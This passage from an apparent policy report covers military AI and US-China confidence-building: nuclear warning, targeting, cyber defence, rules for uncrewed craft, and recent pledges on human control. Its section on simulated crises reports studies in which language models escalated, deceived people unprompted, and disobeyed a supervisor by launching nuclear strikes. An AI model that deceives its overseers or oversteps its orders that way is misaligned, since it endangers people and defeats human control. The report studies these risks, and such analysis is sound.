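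But a government may act on a belief that it is vulnerable even if that belief is wrong. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of a great deal of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, especially from people in the AI business. Some of them have suggested that a power with superintelligent AI might be able to disarm its rivals in a single strike. A government that believes this may disperse its missiles or let junior officers launch them. Information about what AI cannot do could then reassure a rival, although the rival might not believe it.

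### AI advisers in simulated crises

Leaders might also ask a language model how to respond to a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, by having them make decisions for countries in a simulated world. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model simulated the consequences. Some simulations involved an invasion or cyberattack.

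All five models showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the experiment in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and add that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. But most of the models occasionally chose serious violence or nuclear weapons.

These models are now well out of date. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found similar results. In simulated settings, models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning did not make them safer. Lonergan mentions research in which some models, including China's DeepSeek, were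 more inclined to recommend nuclear options, so neither the United States nor China can assume that only the other's software has this problem.

Rare failures could matter if officers consult a model often. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 1% of consultations, and its answers are independent, a staff that consults it fifty times during a crisis has about a 40% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The staff would presumably ignore it. If a model slightly exaggerated the threat every time, the error would be harder to notice and might do more harm.

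The experiments are weak evidence of what would happen in a real command. The simulated leaders could act directly, whereas an officer with an AI adviser still has superiors, standing orders and a career to protect. A model may also respond to a written scenario as if it were a game or a story. Even the newest models in these two experiments are almost two years old, and armed forces can adapt commercial models or give them different instructions. To learn whether AI makes a command more dangerous, researchers would have to put experienced officers through the same crisis with and without it, and let them reject its advice.

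Another weakness of this research is that a test of whether a model is too aggressive would not have detected the failure in the incident with the Chinese ship. The chatbot got a fact wrong, and people responded much as they might have to any report of nuclear components at sea. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chatbot recommended force.

### Choosing targets and planning battles

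In the war with Iran, the American armed forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). According to Air Force Times, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, which helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An armed force that has fought at this speed is unlikely to slow down because a rival asks it to.

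On the same day, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Klare writes that it killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. An investigation was pointing to American responsibility. People who knew its preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

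It is unclear how much AI had to do with this. People have bombed the wrong building because of old maps when no software was involved. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A program that produces targets faster than trained people can check them will make such a shortage worse, even if it makes fewer mistakes per target than they do.

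The two sides share the harm from a targeting error less evenly than the harm from a false nuclear warning, because most of it falls on the people who are bombed. The attacker also loses reputation and perhaps allies, but governments have often accepted those losses. But in a war between nuclear powers, both sides would fear a mistaken strike on a nuclear command post, or on a site that controls both nuclear and conventional forces. A stray attack on a third country could also bring that country into the war against the attacker.

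A rival could see where the bombs fell but not how the attacker chose the targets. If the Pentagon published how Maven ranks targets, an enemy would know how to make a missile launcher look unimportant. A government that wanted to reassure a rival by promising careful human review would have to explain what "careful" means when one person approves dozens of targets an hour.

Confidence-building measures are meant mainly to prevent war, while software of this kind is used mostly after a war has begun. The software could still make war more likely. Horowitz worries that if leaders expect to lose a conventional war very quickly, they may prepare their nuclear forces to launch faster or let commanders launch without further orders. A rival cannot remove that fear by describing its software, because better software gives those leaders more reason to be afraid. Horowitz also notes that war plans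 already allow for rapid conventional defeat, so AI may add less pressure than he fears.

### Automated cyber defence

Suppose Northland's power company, which found foreign software in the grid after the collision in the earlier example, had used a program that could respond without human approval. The program might block the intruder's connection, shut down the infected computers or, if more aggressive, attack the server sending the instructions. Each of these could go wrong in a crisis. Shutting down the computers might cut off power to the naval base. Attacking the server might damage a third-country hospital whose network the intruders were using.

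Northland would gain a lot from responding quickly, because an intruder may copy files or spread to other machines while an engineer is still looking for a manager to approve the response. Northland would also want to hide what triggers the program, since an intruder who knew could avoid the trigger or deliberately set off the program to make Northland damage itself.

While the program acted only inside Northland's networks, Southland would notice only that it had lost contact with its own software. If Southland's intelligence service suddenly lost its access throughout Northland during a crisis, it might suspect that Northland was clearing its networks before an attack, when in fact a program had automatically followed its settings. If both countries used programs that could strike back, each program might treat the other's response as a new attack, and the exchange could go through several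 rounds before anyone in either capital knew about it.

The value of automation is easier to separate from its danger in cyber operations than in target selection. Most of the value comes from protecting one's own computers, while programs that reach outside them create most of the danger to others. Two rivals could agree to require a person's approval for any action beyond their own networks. They would give up little, because a counterattack launched within seconds is likely to hit the wrong server.

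Such a rule would still face the usual problems of cyberspace. The victim would find it hard to prove who had struck back, and harder to prove that nobody had approved it. Many of the programs would belong to companies, which governments control less than they do their armed forces. But a government losing control of its own defences might want the rule for its own benefit, as the Soviet navy did when it was struggling to manage its young captains.

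The table applies the four conditions to all three uses.

| | Nuclear warning and advice | Target selection | Automated cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both lose from an error? | Yes, possibly everything | Mostly if it hits nuclear forces or a third country | Yes, if it disrupts military networks or spreads |
| Can both do without the risky conduct? | Confident states can, but frightened ones may not | No, because speed wins battles | Probably, for automatic counterattacks |
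| Can each see what the other does? | Hardly at all | The strikes, but not how anyone chose them | Only some effects outside the network |
| Does each control those who act for it? | Mostly | Mostly, though companies supply the software | Only partly, since companies run many networks |

### Software that looks the same from outside

None of the three uses fully meets the third condition. Arms control inspectors have sometimes solved similar problems with equipment. Fujimoto and Benz explain that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a neutron detector could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, even though the two missiles looked identical from the outside. Both sides could accept the result because it was a physical measurement that any trained person could repeat.

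AI has no equivalent. Researchers are studying what happens inside these models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the researchers' methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even with the complete program, inspectors could not be sure how it would behave in situations they had not tested. The host could also show them a version that always asked for human approval and install a different one overnight, whereas somebody would notice if a destroyer's guns were changed between annual reviews.

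States could remedy this by disclosing their test results, but the results would also show enemies when a system fails and therefore how to defeat it. If a drone's software confuses fishing boats with patrol boats in heavy rain, an enemy that knows this will wait for heavy rain. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with weapons inspections. Horowitz adds that disclosure might help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and so more effective. American officials are likely to be especially cautious about this, because they fear that China will overtake them.

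Private companies complicate matters further because they lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. These companies also compete fiercely with one another. The chatbot in the ship incident may have been a commercial product or a government tool, but a former senior official said there is little difference because the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products with cosmetic changes.

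A government that promised a rival to use AI in a certain way would therefore depend partly on suppliers who had made no such promise. Those suppliers may also disagree with the government about how AI should be used. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company. SpaceXAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon have since reached agreements with the defence department. Foreign observers probably learned more from the public dispute with Anthropic than they would have from an official statement on responsible AI, although nobody intended it as a confidence-building measure.

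Because AI is a general-purpose technology, it is also hard to say what a measure should cover. The same model can summarise a logistics report and assess a ship's cargo, and an analyst may not think of the second task as a military use of AI. A naval agreement can define a warship, but a definition of "military AI" broad enough to include the chatbot that nearly caused the boarding would also include much of the Pentagon's other software.

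Lonergan thinks that great powers will resist any constraint on AI while it is changing so fast and they do not know what military advantages it may bring. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the US analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against arms control from the same premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. These objections to arms control have less force against confidence-building measures. A government does not need to know how valuable AI will be in 2030 to tell another government about an accident today. But secrecy and the difficulty of checking software hinder openness as much as they hinder limits on AI.

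### What rivals could share

Perry World House considers some of these obstacles overstated. It argues that the relevant pace is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and they absorb new technology slowly because they have to change their training, doctrine and habits. An agreement made now could therefore stay relevant for years. The commercial origins of AI may even help, because companies and outside researchers have published many of their testing methods, which governments could refer to without discussing classified programs.

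The argument about pace is more convincing for nuclear command than for the rest of the armed forces. More than a million people started using GenAI.mil within months, and the false report about the Chinese ship suggests that they received the tool before they had learned to use it safely. A nuclear command, by contrast, has strong reasons to adopt AI slowly. Horowitz notes that the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces.

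Governments can describe how they test a military AI system without publishing the results. An air force might explain that it inserts false alarms into exercises to see whether officers challenge the computer, without revealing how often they fail to. It might also explain who has the authority to withdraw a system after a failure. A rival that had not thought of inserting false alarms could copy the idea, and both would be safer.

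Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes something close to this, with technical experts from government agencies in both countries meeting regularly to share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. The experts would not negotiate concessions, and any "red lines" would come later, if trust improved. Carnegie Endowment (2026) would limit what the experts share. For example, they should not explain how they try to make models reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the risks. The American government would consult AI companies on where to set these limits, while bearing in mind that the companies have their own interests.

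Horowitz looks for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state can help a rival install better locks without making the rival's weapons more powerful. He admits it is unclear how this would work technically for AI, where safety and performance are hard to separate. For example, software that stops mistaking fishing boats for warships is safer for fishermen but also more effective against warships.

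A useful test of shared interest is whether a government would be glad if its rival adopted the same improvement. It should welcome better nuclear warning, better training for the officers who receive the warnings, and a rule that a person has to approve a launch. It would have mixed feelings about more accurate target selection, and its intelligence officers would not want the rival to have better network defences. Rivals therefore have much more to share about nuclear forces than about target selection or network defence, which fits Perry World House's view that AI in nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other military uses of AI.

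Chinese and American experts seem willing to talk. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, a speaker describes unofficial meetings between the two countries that have continued for several years despite worsening relations, and says that many participants on both sides have similar concerns. But people who attend such meetings are probably more worried about AI than their governments are. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that China may see ambitious proposals as a covert way to contain it, and that it is hesitant to offer the openness that arms control requires. A country that believes it is behind has more reason to avoid openness, which could reveal how far behind it is.

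A country can take some steps without the other side's consent. The United States could publish a rule requiring analysts to label any intelligence report written with AI, and requiring a second person to check it against the original evidence before anyone acts on it. China could not verify that American analysts followed the rule, but publishing it would reveal no secrets. If analysts did follow it, a false report about a Chinese ship would be less likely to reach the people who plan boardings.

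## Rules for encounters between uncrewed and autonomous systems

Encounters involving drones and uncrewed ships are the part of military AI that most resembles the problem addressed by the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Anyone nearby can watch how these craft move, whereas no rival can check how American analysts use a chatbot. One such encounter took place over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, when two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a remotely piloted surveillance drone. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times. At about 7:03 a.m. Central European Time, one of them struck its propeller, and the Americans had to bring the drone down in international waters.

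RNZ's *The Black Sea drone incident highlights the loose rules* (2023) reports that Russia denied its aircraft had touched the drone and warned that it would react "proportionately" to future American "provocations". But the drone's camera had filmed a fighter approaching and releasing fuel, and then the damaged propeller. The US Navy asks its crews to collect this kind of evidence at sea.

### A gap in the old agreements

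Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer, writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighters would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement's text supports this reading. Article I defines aircraft as military "manned" craft, so Russian pilots must take the greatest caution around crewed American aircraft but not around drones.

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1989) has a broader definition, which covers "any military aircraft" except spacecraft, and it aims to protect equipment as well as people. The MQ-9 fits that definition, but the agreement restricts only four activities, which concern borders, lasers, special caution areas and command networks, and dumping fuel on a drone is not one of them. The Americans would have had a better case if the Russians had brought the drone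 down by jamming its control link, because the agreement's definition of interference includes hampering the signals that control equipment.

Ships raise a similar difficulty because the law of the sea requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline, according to RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore. Article I of the 1972 agreement defines warships in much the same way. A navy might argue that an uncrewed vessel is an auxiliary, which the article defines by its flag. Lawyers disagree about what "manned" means, according to *From technology to law*. They also disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a vessel at all, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that the craft's freedom of navigation may depend on the answer.

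The last three rows of the table follow Shugart.

| Agreement | How it treats uncrewed craft |
|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Excludes uncrewed aircraft and defines a warship partly by its crew |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | Covers any military aircraft or ship, but only four kinds of activity |
| US-China memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014 | Seems to exclude uncrewed warships, and has no rule against jamming them or blinding their sensors |
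| US-China supplement on encounters in the air, 2015 | Has collision rules that are ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Excludes uncrewed vessels and provides no way to communicate with them |

### What a new agreement might contain

In the 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for craft in the air and at sea. They wanted to make these craft more predictable and reduce doubt about whether a person had intended a machine's actions. The MQ-9 had a pilot who could watch the fighters approach, but an autonomous craft performs some tasks without anyone directing each step. They observed that a human officer can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while machines in 2021 could only follow their programming. Language models can now interpret such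 guidance, but a rival still cannot know whether a particular vessel carries one, or how the model would apply the guidance in a confrontation.

Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre draw on prize law, which European states developed between the 12th and 19th centuries for ships at war. Captains were out of contact with their governments for long periods, so the rules specified which ships they could attack, how to mark their own ships and how to treat captured crews.

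Shugart prefers amending the existing agreements to writing a new one, because states accept new rules more easily when they build on old ones. In the most modest version, the United States and China would extend their agreements to uncrewed craft and promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable. Shugart includes all uncrewed craft, which makes sense because a captain who meets one cannot tell how much control a person has over its steering.

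Negotiators would probably argue again about whether to set fixed distances. These would be even more necessary for software than they were for the young Soviet captains of 1971, because a programmer has to translate "well clear" into metres whatever the diplomats agree. But a rival can exploit a known distance. If a vessel always turns away when another comes within 500 metres, a rival can herd it off course with a cheap motorboat. A navy could publish the distance its vessels will keep from others and hide the distance at which they give way, although a patient rival would discover the hidden distance by trial and error.

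Uncrewed craft may lack the equipment to communicate on the usual frequencies, so Shugart wants standard signals for them, including one to warn other ships that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under control. A government might hesitate to send that signal because a rival would also learn that a valuable machine was drifting unattended. The 2014 memorandum already says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. Extending that rule to uncrewed craft would make it less risky to admit that one was out of control.

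Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. They compare this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. The comparison also shows the difficulty, since observers can't see a craft's programming the way they can see missiles. Many craft switch between modes during a mission, and operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misread could be worse than no signal. A mark that means only "nobody aboard" would be more useful than one for the degree of autonomy, because it tells another captain not to expect an answer to a lamp or a shout, and others can eventually check whether the mark is true.

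The 1972 agreement relied on each navy to answer for its captains. Shugart notes that the international collision regulations still need amending to settle the role of the master and the responsibility of remote operators for uncrewed ships. Between governments, the simplest rule would be that a state answers for everything the craft it deploys do, including their malfunctions. Horowitz and Scharre would add advance information about deployments in disputed areas and regular consultation between the armed forces, perhaps with a hotline for incidents.

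A state could also announce rules for its own craft. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a country declaring that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired on. If every country did this and no craft fired first, nobody would have a reason to start shooting. But a programmer would have to decide in advance whether a jet of water, a flare or a warning shot counts as an attack. In 2009, for example, the crew of the USNS Victorious turned a water hose on Chinese fishing boats.

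### Two vessels with nobody aboard

Suppose Northland, one of the rivals in the earlier example, sends an uncrewed vessel to tow a listening cable near the disputed island, and Southland sends an uncrewed patrol vessel to follow it. Both vessels steer themselves, and an operator ashore in each country supervises a dozen such vessels by satellite. The two governments have agreed to apply the 1972 procedures to uncrewed vessels.

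At first this works well. The vessels detect each other by radar, and their courses cross. Under the collision regulations, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed. Software can follow this rule. Signalling may be easier than it was between crews, because a computer can easily process the 1974 code's short groups of letters and numbers. Southland's vessel signals that it will cross astern at 600 metres, and Northland's replies "ZL1", meaning received and understood.

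Then Southland's patrol vessel turns too early and heads for the cable. Northland's vessel signals it to keep clear. Southland's vessel replies "ZL1" but does not change course. A human captain who acknowledged the signal and kept going would be defying it, but a machine's reply may show only that its radio works. Nobody is on the bridge to hail, and the one person who could explain is ashore supervising eleven other vessels and may not have noticed.

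An officer on Northland's vessel could have considered whether this was an attack, a bluff or a steering fault. With no officer aboard, the vessel does what its programmers chose months ago. If they had told it to avoid any collision, Southland could drive it away whenever it liked. They instead told it to hold its course, and the patrol vessel cuts the cable.

The reporting procedure can still be used and may improve. Northland has film and a record of every position, speed and signal to the second, which few crews could have produced in 1972. Its naval attaché complains, and Southland answers that faulty software failed to recognise the cable. An admiral could have asked a captain what he saw and why he turned, but Southland's engineers may need weeks to answer the same questions about a program. The data supporting their explanation would also reveal how the vessel identifies other ships,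 so Southland refuses to hand the data over. Even if it did, Northland could not be sure that nobody had altered them.

At the next review, Southland promises to correct the fault. A navy has to retrain its officers a few at a time, but it can update a whole fleet's software overnight. Vessels of the same type run the same software, so all of them may have the fault until the update. Northland cannot inspect the new software, but it can count how many of its cables Southland's vessels cut over the following year.

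### How states react to losing a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses the two cases in *Wargame of Drones* to introduce a theory of "remote-controlled restraint". The theory predicts that a government will retaliate less when it loses only a machine, because it will be less angry and see less need to weaken its attacker.

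To test the theory, Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

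None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes on Katunia, but all three teams in the crewed games did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and the same three teams would have chosen strikes either way, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance of all three being in the crewed games. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill.

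Those who lost a drone still wanted to respond, and proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One team threatened to strike if it lost another.

The games compared the loss of a drone with the loss of an aircraft whose crew died, so they cannot show whether people care about the deaths or about the crewed aircraft itself. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American officers helps separate the two because it varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Officers chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they favoured a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

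This is fairly good evidence about American officers and a single lost drone. Politicians may respond differently, although President Donald Trump reasoned in much the same way in 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. A country with few drones might retaliate sooner, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses from any country. The experiments also did not test what happens when a drone does the damage. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* examines whether a victim regards a strike from an uncrewed craft differently. If an autonomous vessel rams a crewed ship and kills sailors, the victim has no obvious reason for restraint.

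Governments are also more tempted to attack a rival's drone when they know the rival will probably tolerate the loss. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. In a talk on his later work, described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called this a moral hazard and said he expected more frequent but less intense confrontations.

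Whether that makes war less likely depends on how many aircraft are shot down and how often a shootdown leads to further fighting. Suppose that one in five shootdowns of crewed aircraft led to further fighting, but only one in fifty shootdowns of drones did. Drones would then make a region safer unless rivals shot down more than ten times as many of them as they would crewed aircraft. Nobody has good figures for either escalation rate.

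Like better signals, drones can weaken the case for an agreement by reducing the expected loss from a clash. If pL fell from 1 to 0.3 in the first example of the harassment model, each navy would get 2 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from mutual harassment and 0 from restraint, so neither would want rules. Expensive drones have the opposite effect. If harassment reduced its victim's payoff by 1.5 instead of 1, with pL still at 0.3, mutual harassment would be worth −0.1, and both navies would again gain slightly from an agreement. Governments would probably take more interest in protecting large surveillance drones and uncrewed ships than cheap ones.

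### Would rivals accept the rules?

Horowitz concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that outsiders will always be somewhat unsure how autonomous a system is. This uncertainty matters less for rules of conduct than for arms control, because a fighter crew can see a drone cut across its path without knowing whether a human or software steered it. Shugart likewise recommends limiting the rules to behaviour that the other side can verify.

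The objection is stronger against marking autonomous systems. A state might label a remotely steered boat "autonomous" so that rivals keep their distance. It might also leave an autonomous boat unmarked, because a rival would be more willing to ram a boat with nobody aboard.

A government could also order an act and blame the machine, much as it can now blame fishermen or hackers. Making states answerable for malfunctions would remove some of the advantage of this excuse, since they would still face complaints and have to pay for the damage. Repeated incidents would help to expose a false excuse, but only to a limited extent, because a real software fault can recur whenever the same conditions do. Once the victim has reported a fault, however, the owner can correct it or withdraw the craft. If the incidents continue after that, the government has at least decided to tolerate them.

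Horowitz notes that when software is involved, even an honest government finds it hard to convince a rival that an incident was an accident. An agreement might help if states promptly reported malfunctions under it, including minor ones that embarrassed only themselves. A government with a record of such reports would be easier to believe after a serious accident.

The hardest objection to answer is that the rules would protect drones the other side wants gone. In March 2023 an American intelligence drone was flying near Crimea while Russia was at war in Ukraine, so a rule requiring Russian pilots to leave it alone would have favoured the United States. China objects to American surveillance off its coast for similar reasons. According to Shugart, China deliberately makes encounters seem more dangerous to discourage American operations, and treats crisis lines as a reward for better behaviour.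 Russia and China both fail the second of the four conditions, because they would have to give up conduct they value for the danger it creates.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could keep autonomous craft out of some areas, possibly including other countries' exclusive economic zones. This might interest China, but the United States would be accepting a limit on autonomous craft that it has always refused for crewed ships and aircraft. Shugart proposes a more modest version, in which either side could announce during a crisis that it would operate only unarmed craft in a certain area, without accepting any permanent limit.

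Countries' interests may converge as more of them depend on uncrewed craft. China already uses drones to watch contested parts of the East and South China Seas, and it has as much reason as the United States to want to avoid losing them. Even then, an agreement might not survive a conflict. Horowitz and Scharre recall that submarines in the First World War could not obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules collapsed. Shugart thinks the measures may fail earlier, in a full-blown crisis, when either side might deliberately attack uncrewed craft to apply pressure without killing anyone.

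The idea has had some support in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. By 2026 sixty countries had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, counted that declaration among existing confidence-building measures. But in 2026 he still described an autonomous incidents agreement as something governments could negotiate, and suggested building it on the talks the United States and China already hold about maritime incidents.

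## US-China pledges and channels for AI incidents

An agreement on autonomous craft is still a proposal, but the United States and China have made several shorter promises about military AI. In September 2026 they also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The promises commit both governments to very little. The channel could do more, but its value depends on details that they have not published.

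### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. It is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to use military AI in line with the laws of war and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also agree to test their systems, train operators not to trust them blindly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

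Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. China did sign a vaguer call to action at the same conference, so it may have been unwilling to endorse a text that the United States had written.

The declaration meets the first two of the four conditions fairly well, because it asks armed forces to do things they should want to do anyway. It fails the third because an endorsing state does not have to show anyone its test results or training manuals, so a rival learns only that the state has made a promise. The countries that most need to reassure one another about AI have not all endorsed it. The original version also included a sentence that states should keep humans in control of the actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the version it opened for endorsement later in 2023.

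Separately, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold direct government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The Geneva meeting concentrated on military uses, and Brookings calls it "a mismatch". The Americans sent technical experts led by a White House adviser and a State Department official, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

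The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing treated it partly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risks. Both aims are reasonable, but engineers who want to discuss how to test a model will make little progress with diplomats who have come to improve relations.

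### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, about sixty countries had endorsed a document containing a similar sentence, but China declined to. Xi may have found it easier to say this to the American president than to accept it as one item in a long text by other states.

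The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the software that warns of an attack or advises a leader how to respond, although a false alarm would probably start with that software. A president who ordered a launch because software misidentified a flock of birds as a missile would still have kept the promise. The 2022 American policy also covers informing the president.

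The first two of the four conditions hold easily here, since neither leader has shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. China's Communist Party also has its own reason to agree, because it insists on controlling the armed forces itself. The third condition fails, as it does for any promise about nuclear command, but neither side has much temptation to cheat. The statement recorded restraint that both governments already exercised, and it may be most useful as a starting point for harder questions about warning systems.

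### What the two governments announced in September 2026

After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chen reported for Reuters that these would be the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term (*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026).

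The AI talks were in the end attached to trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, and that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was "very important" (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade. Its only sentence on AI says that the teams discussed it.

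Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The table compares the American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese list, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American list | Chinese list |
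|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which it says the leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | No mention in the reprint | The two militaries will conclude one "as soon as possible" |
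| Arms control | Trump argued for three-way talks with Russia | No mention |

The two texts describe the channel in nearly identical words, which suggests that officials negotiated that sentence together. Neither text defines an incident or names the people who will receive the messages. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the channel "Nuclear-Hotline-Style" in its headline, but the governments did not use that term, and a line between presidents would be very different from an email address for technicians.

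The disagreement over names is less important than it looks, as long as the officials at each end know that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. The memorandum, which China put outside the eight numbered results as an agreement between the armed forces, matters more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributed it to the Chinese foreign ministry. The American list omits it, but this may mean little because that list was written to advertise gains for Americans, from coal exports to pandas.

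The memorandum would fit the four conditions better than anything else the two governments announced. Neither military wants an unplanned fight, and a rule about whom to call would not require either to stop operating anywhere. Each can see the other's ships and aircraft, and each commands its own. But the two militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, and in 2015 they agreed on procedures for using it in a crisis. The memorandum will help only if it changes what happens when one side calls. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry described an exchange of views and did not mention a signing.

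### Three versions of one promise

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). His statement could apply to civilian as well as military AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV reported on the meeting and its aftermath (*Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

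Bessent described a more specific understanding on television the next day. His words, quoted at length in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), contain three different promises. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described an agreement that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

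Taken literally, the first promise would require a person to take part every time a missile defence system chose which incoming rocket to shoot at first. The last promise would require almost nothing, since no government launches a major operation without any human involvement, and even the American campaign against Iran would have satisfied it.

It is also uncertain what Xi agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o*). Bessent may have been summarising a friendly conversation that neither leader meant as a commitment.

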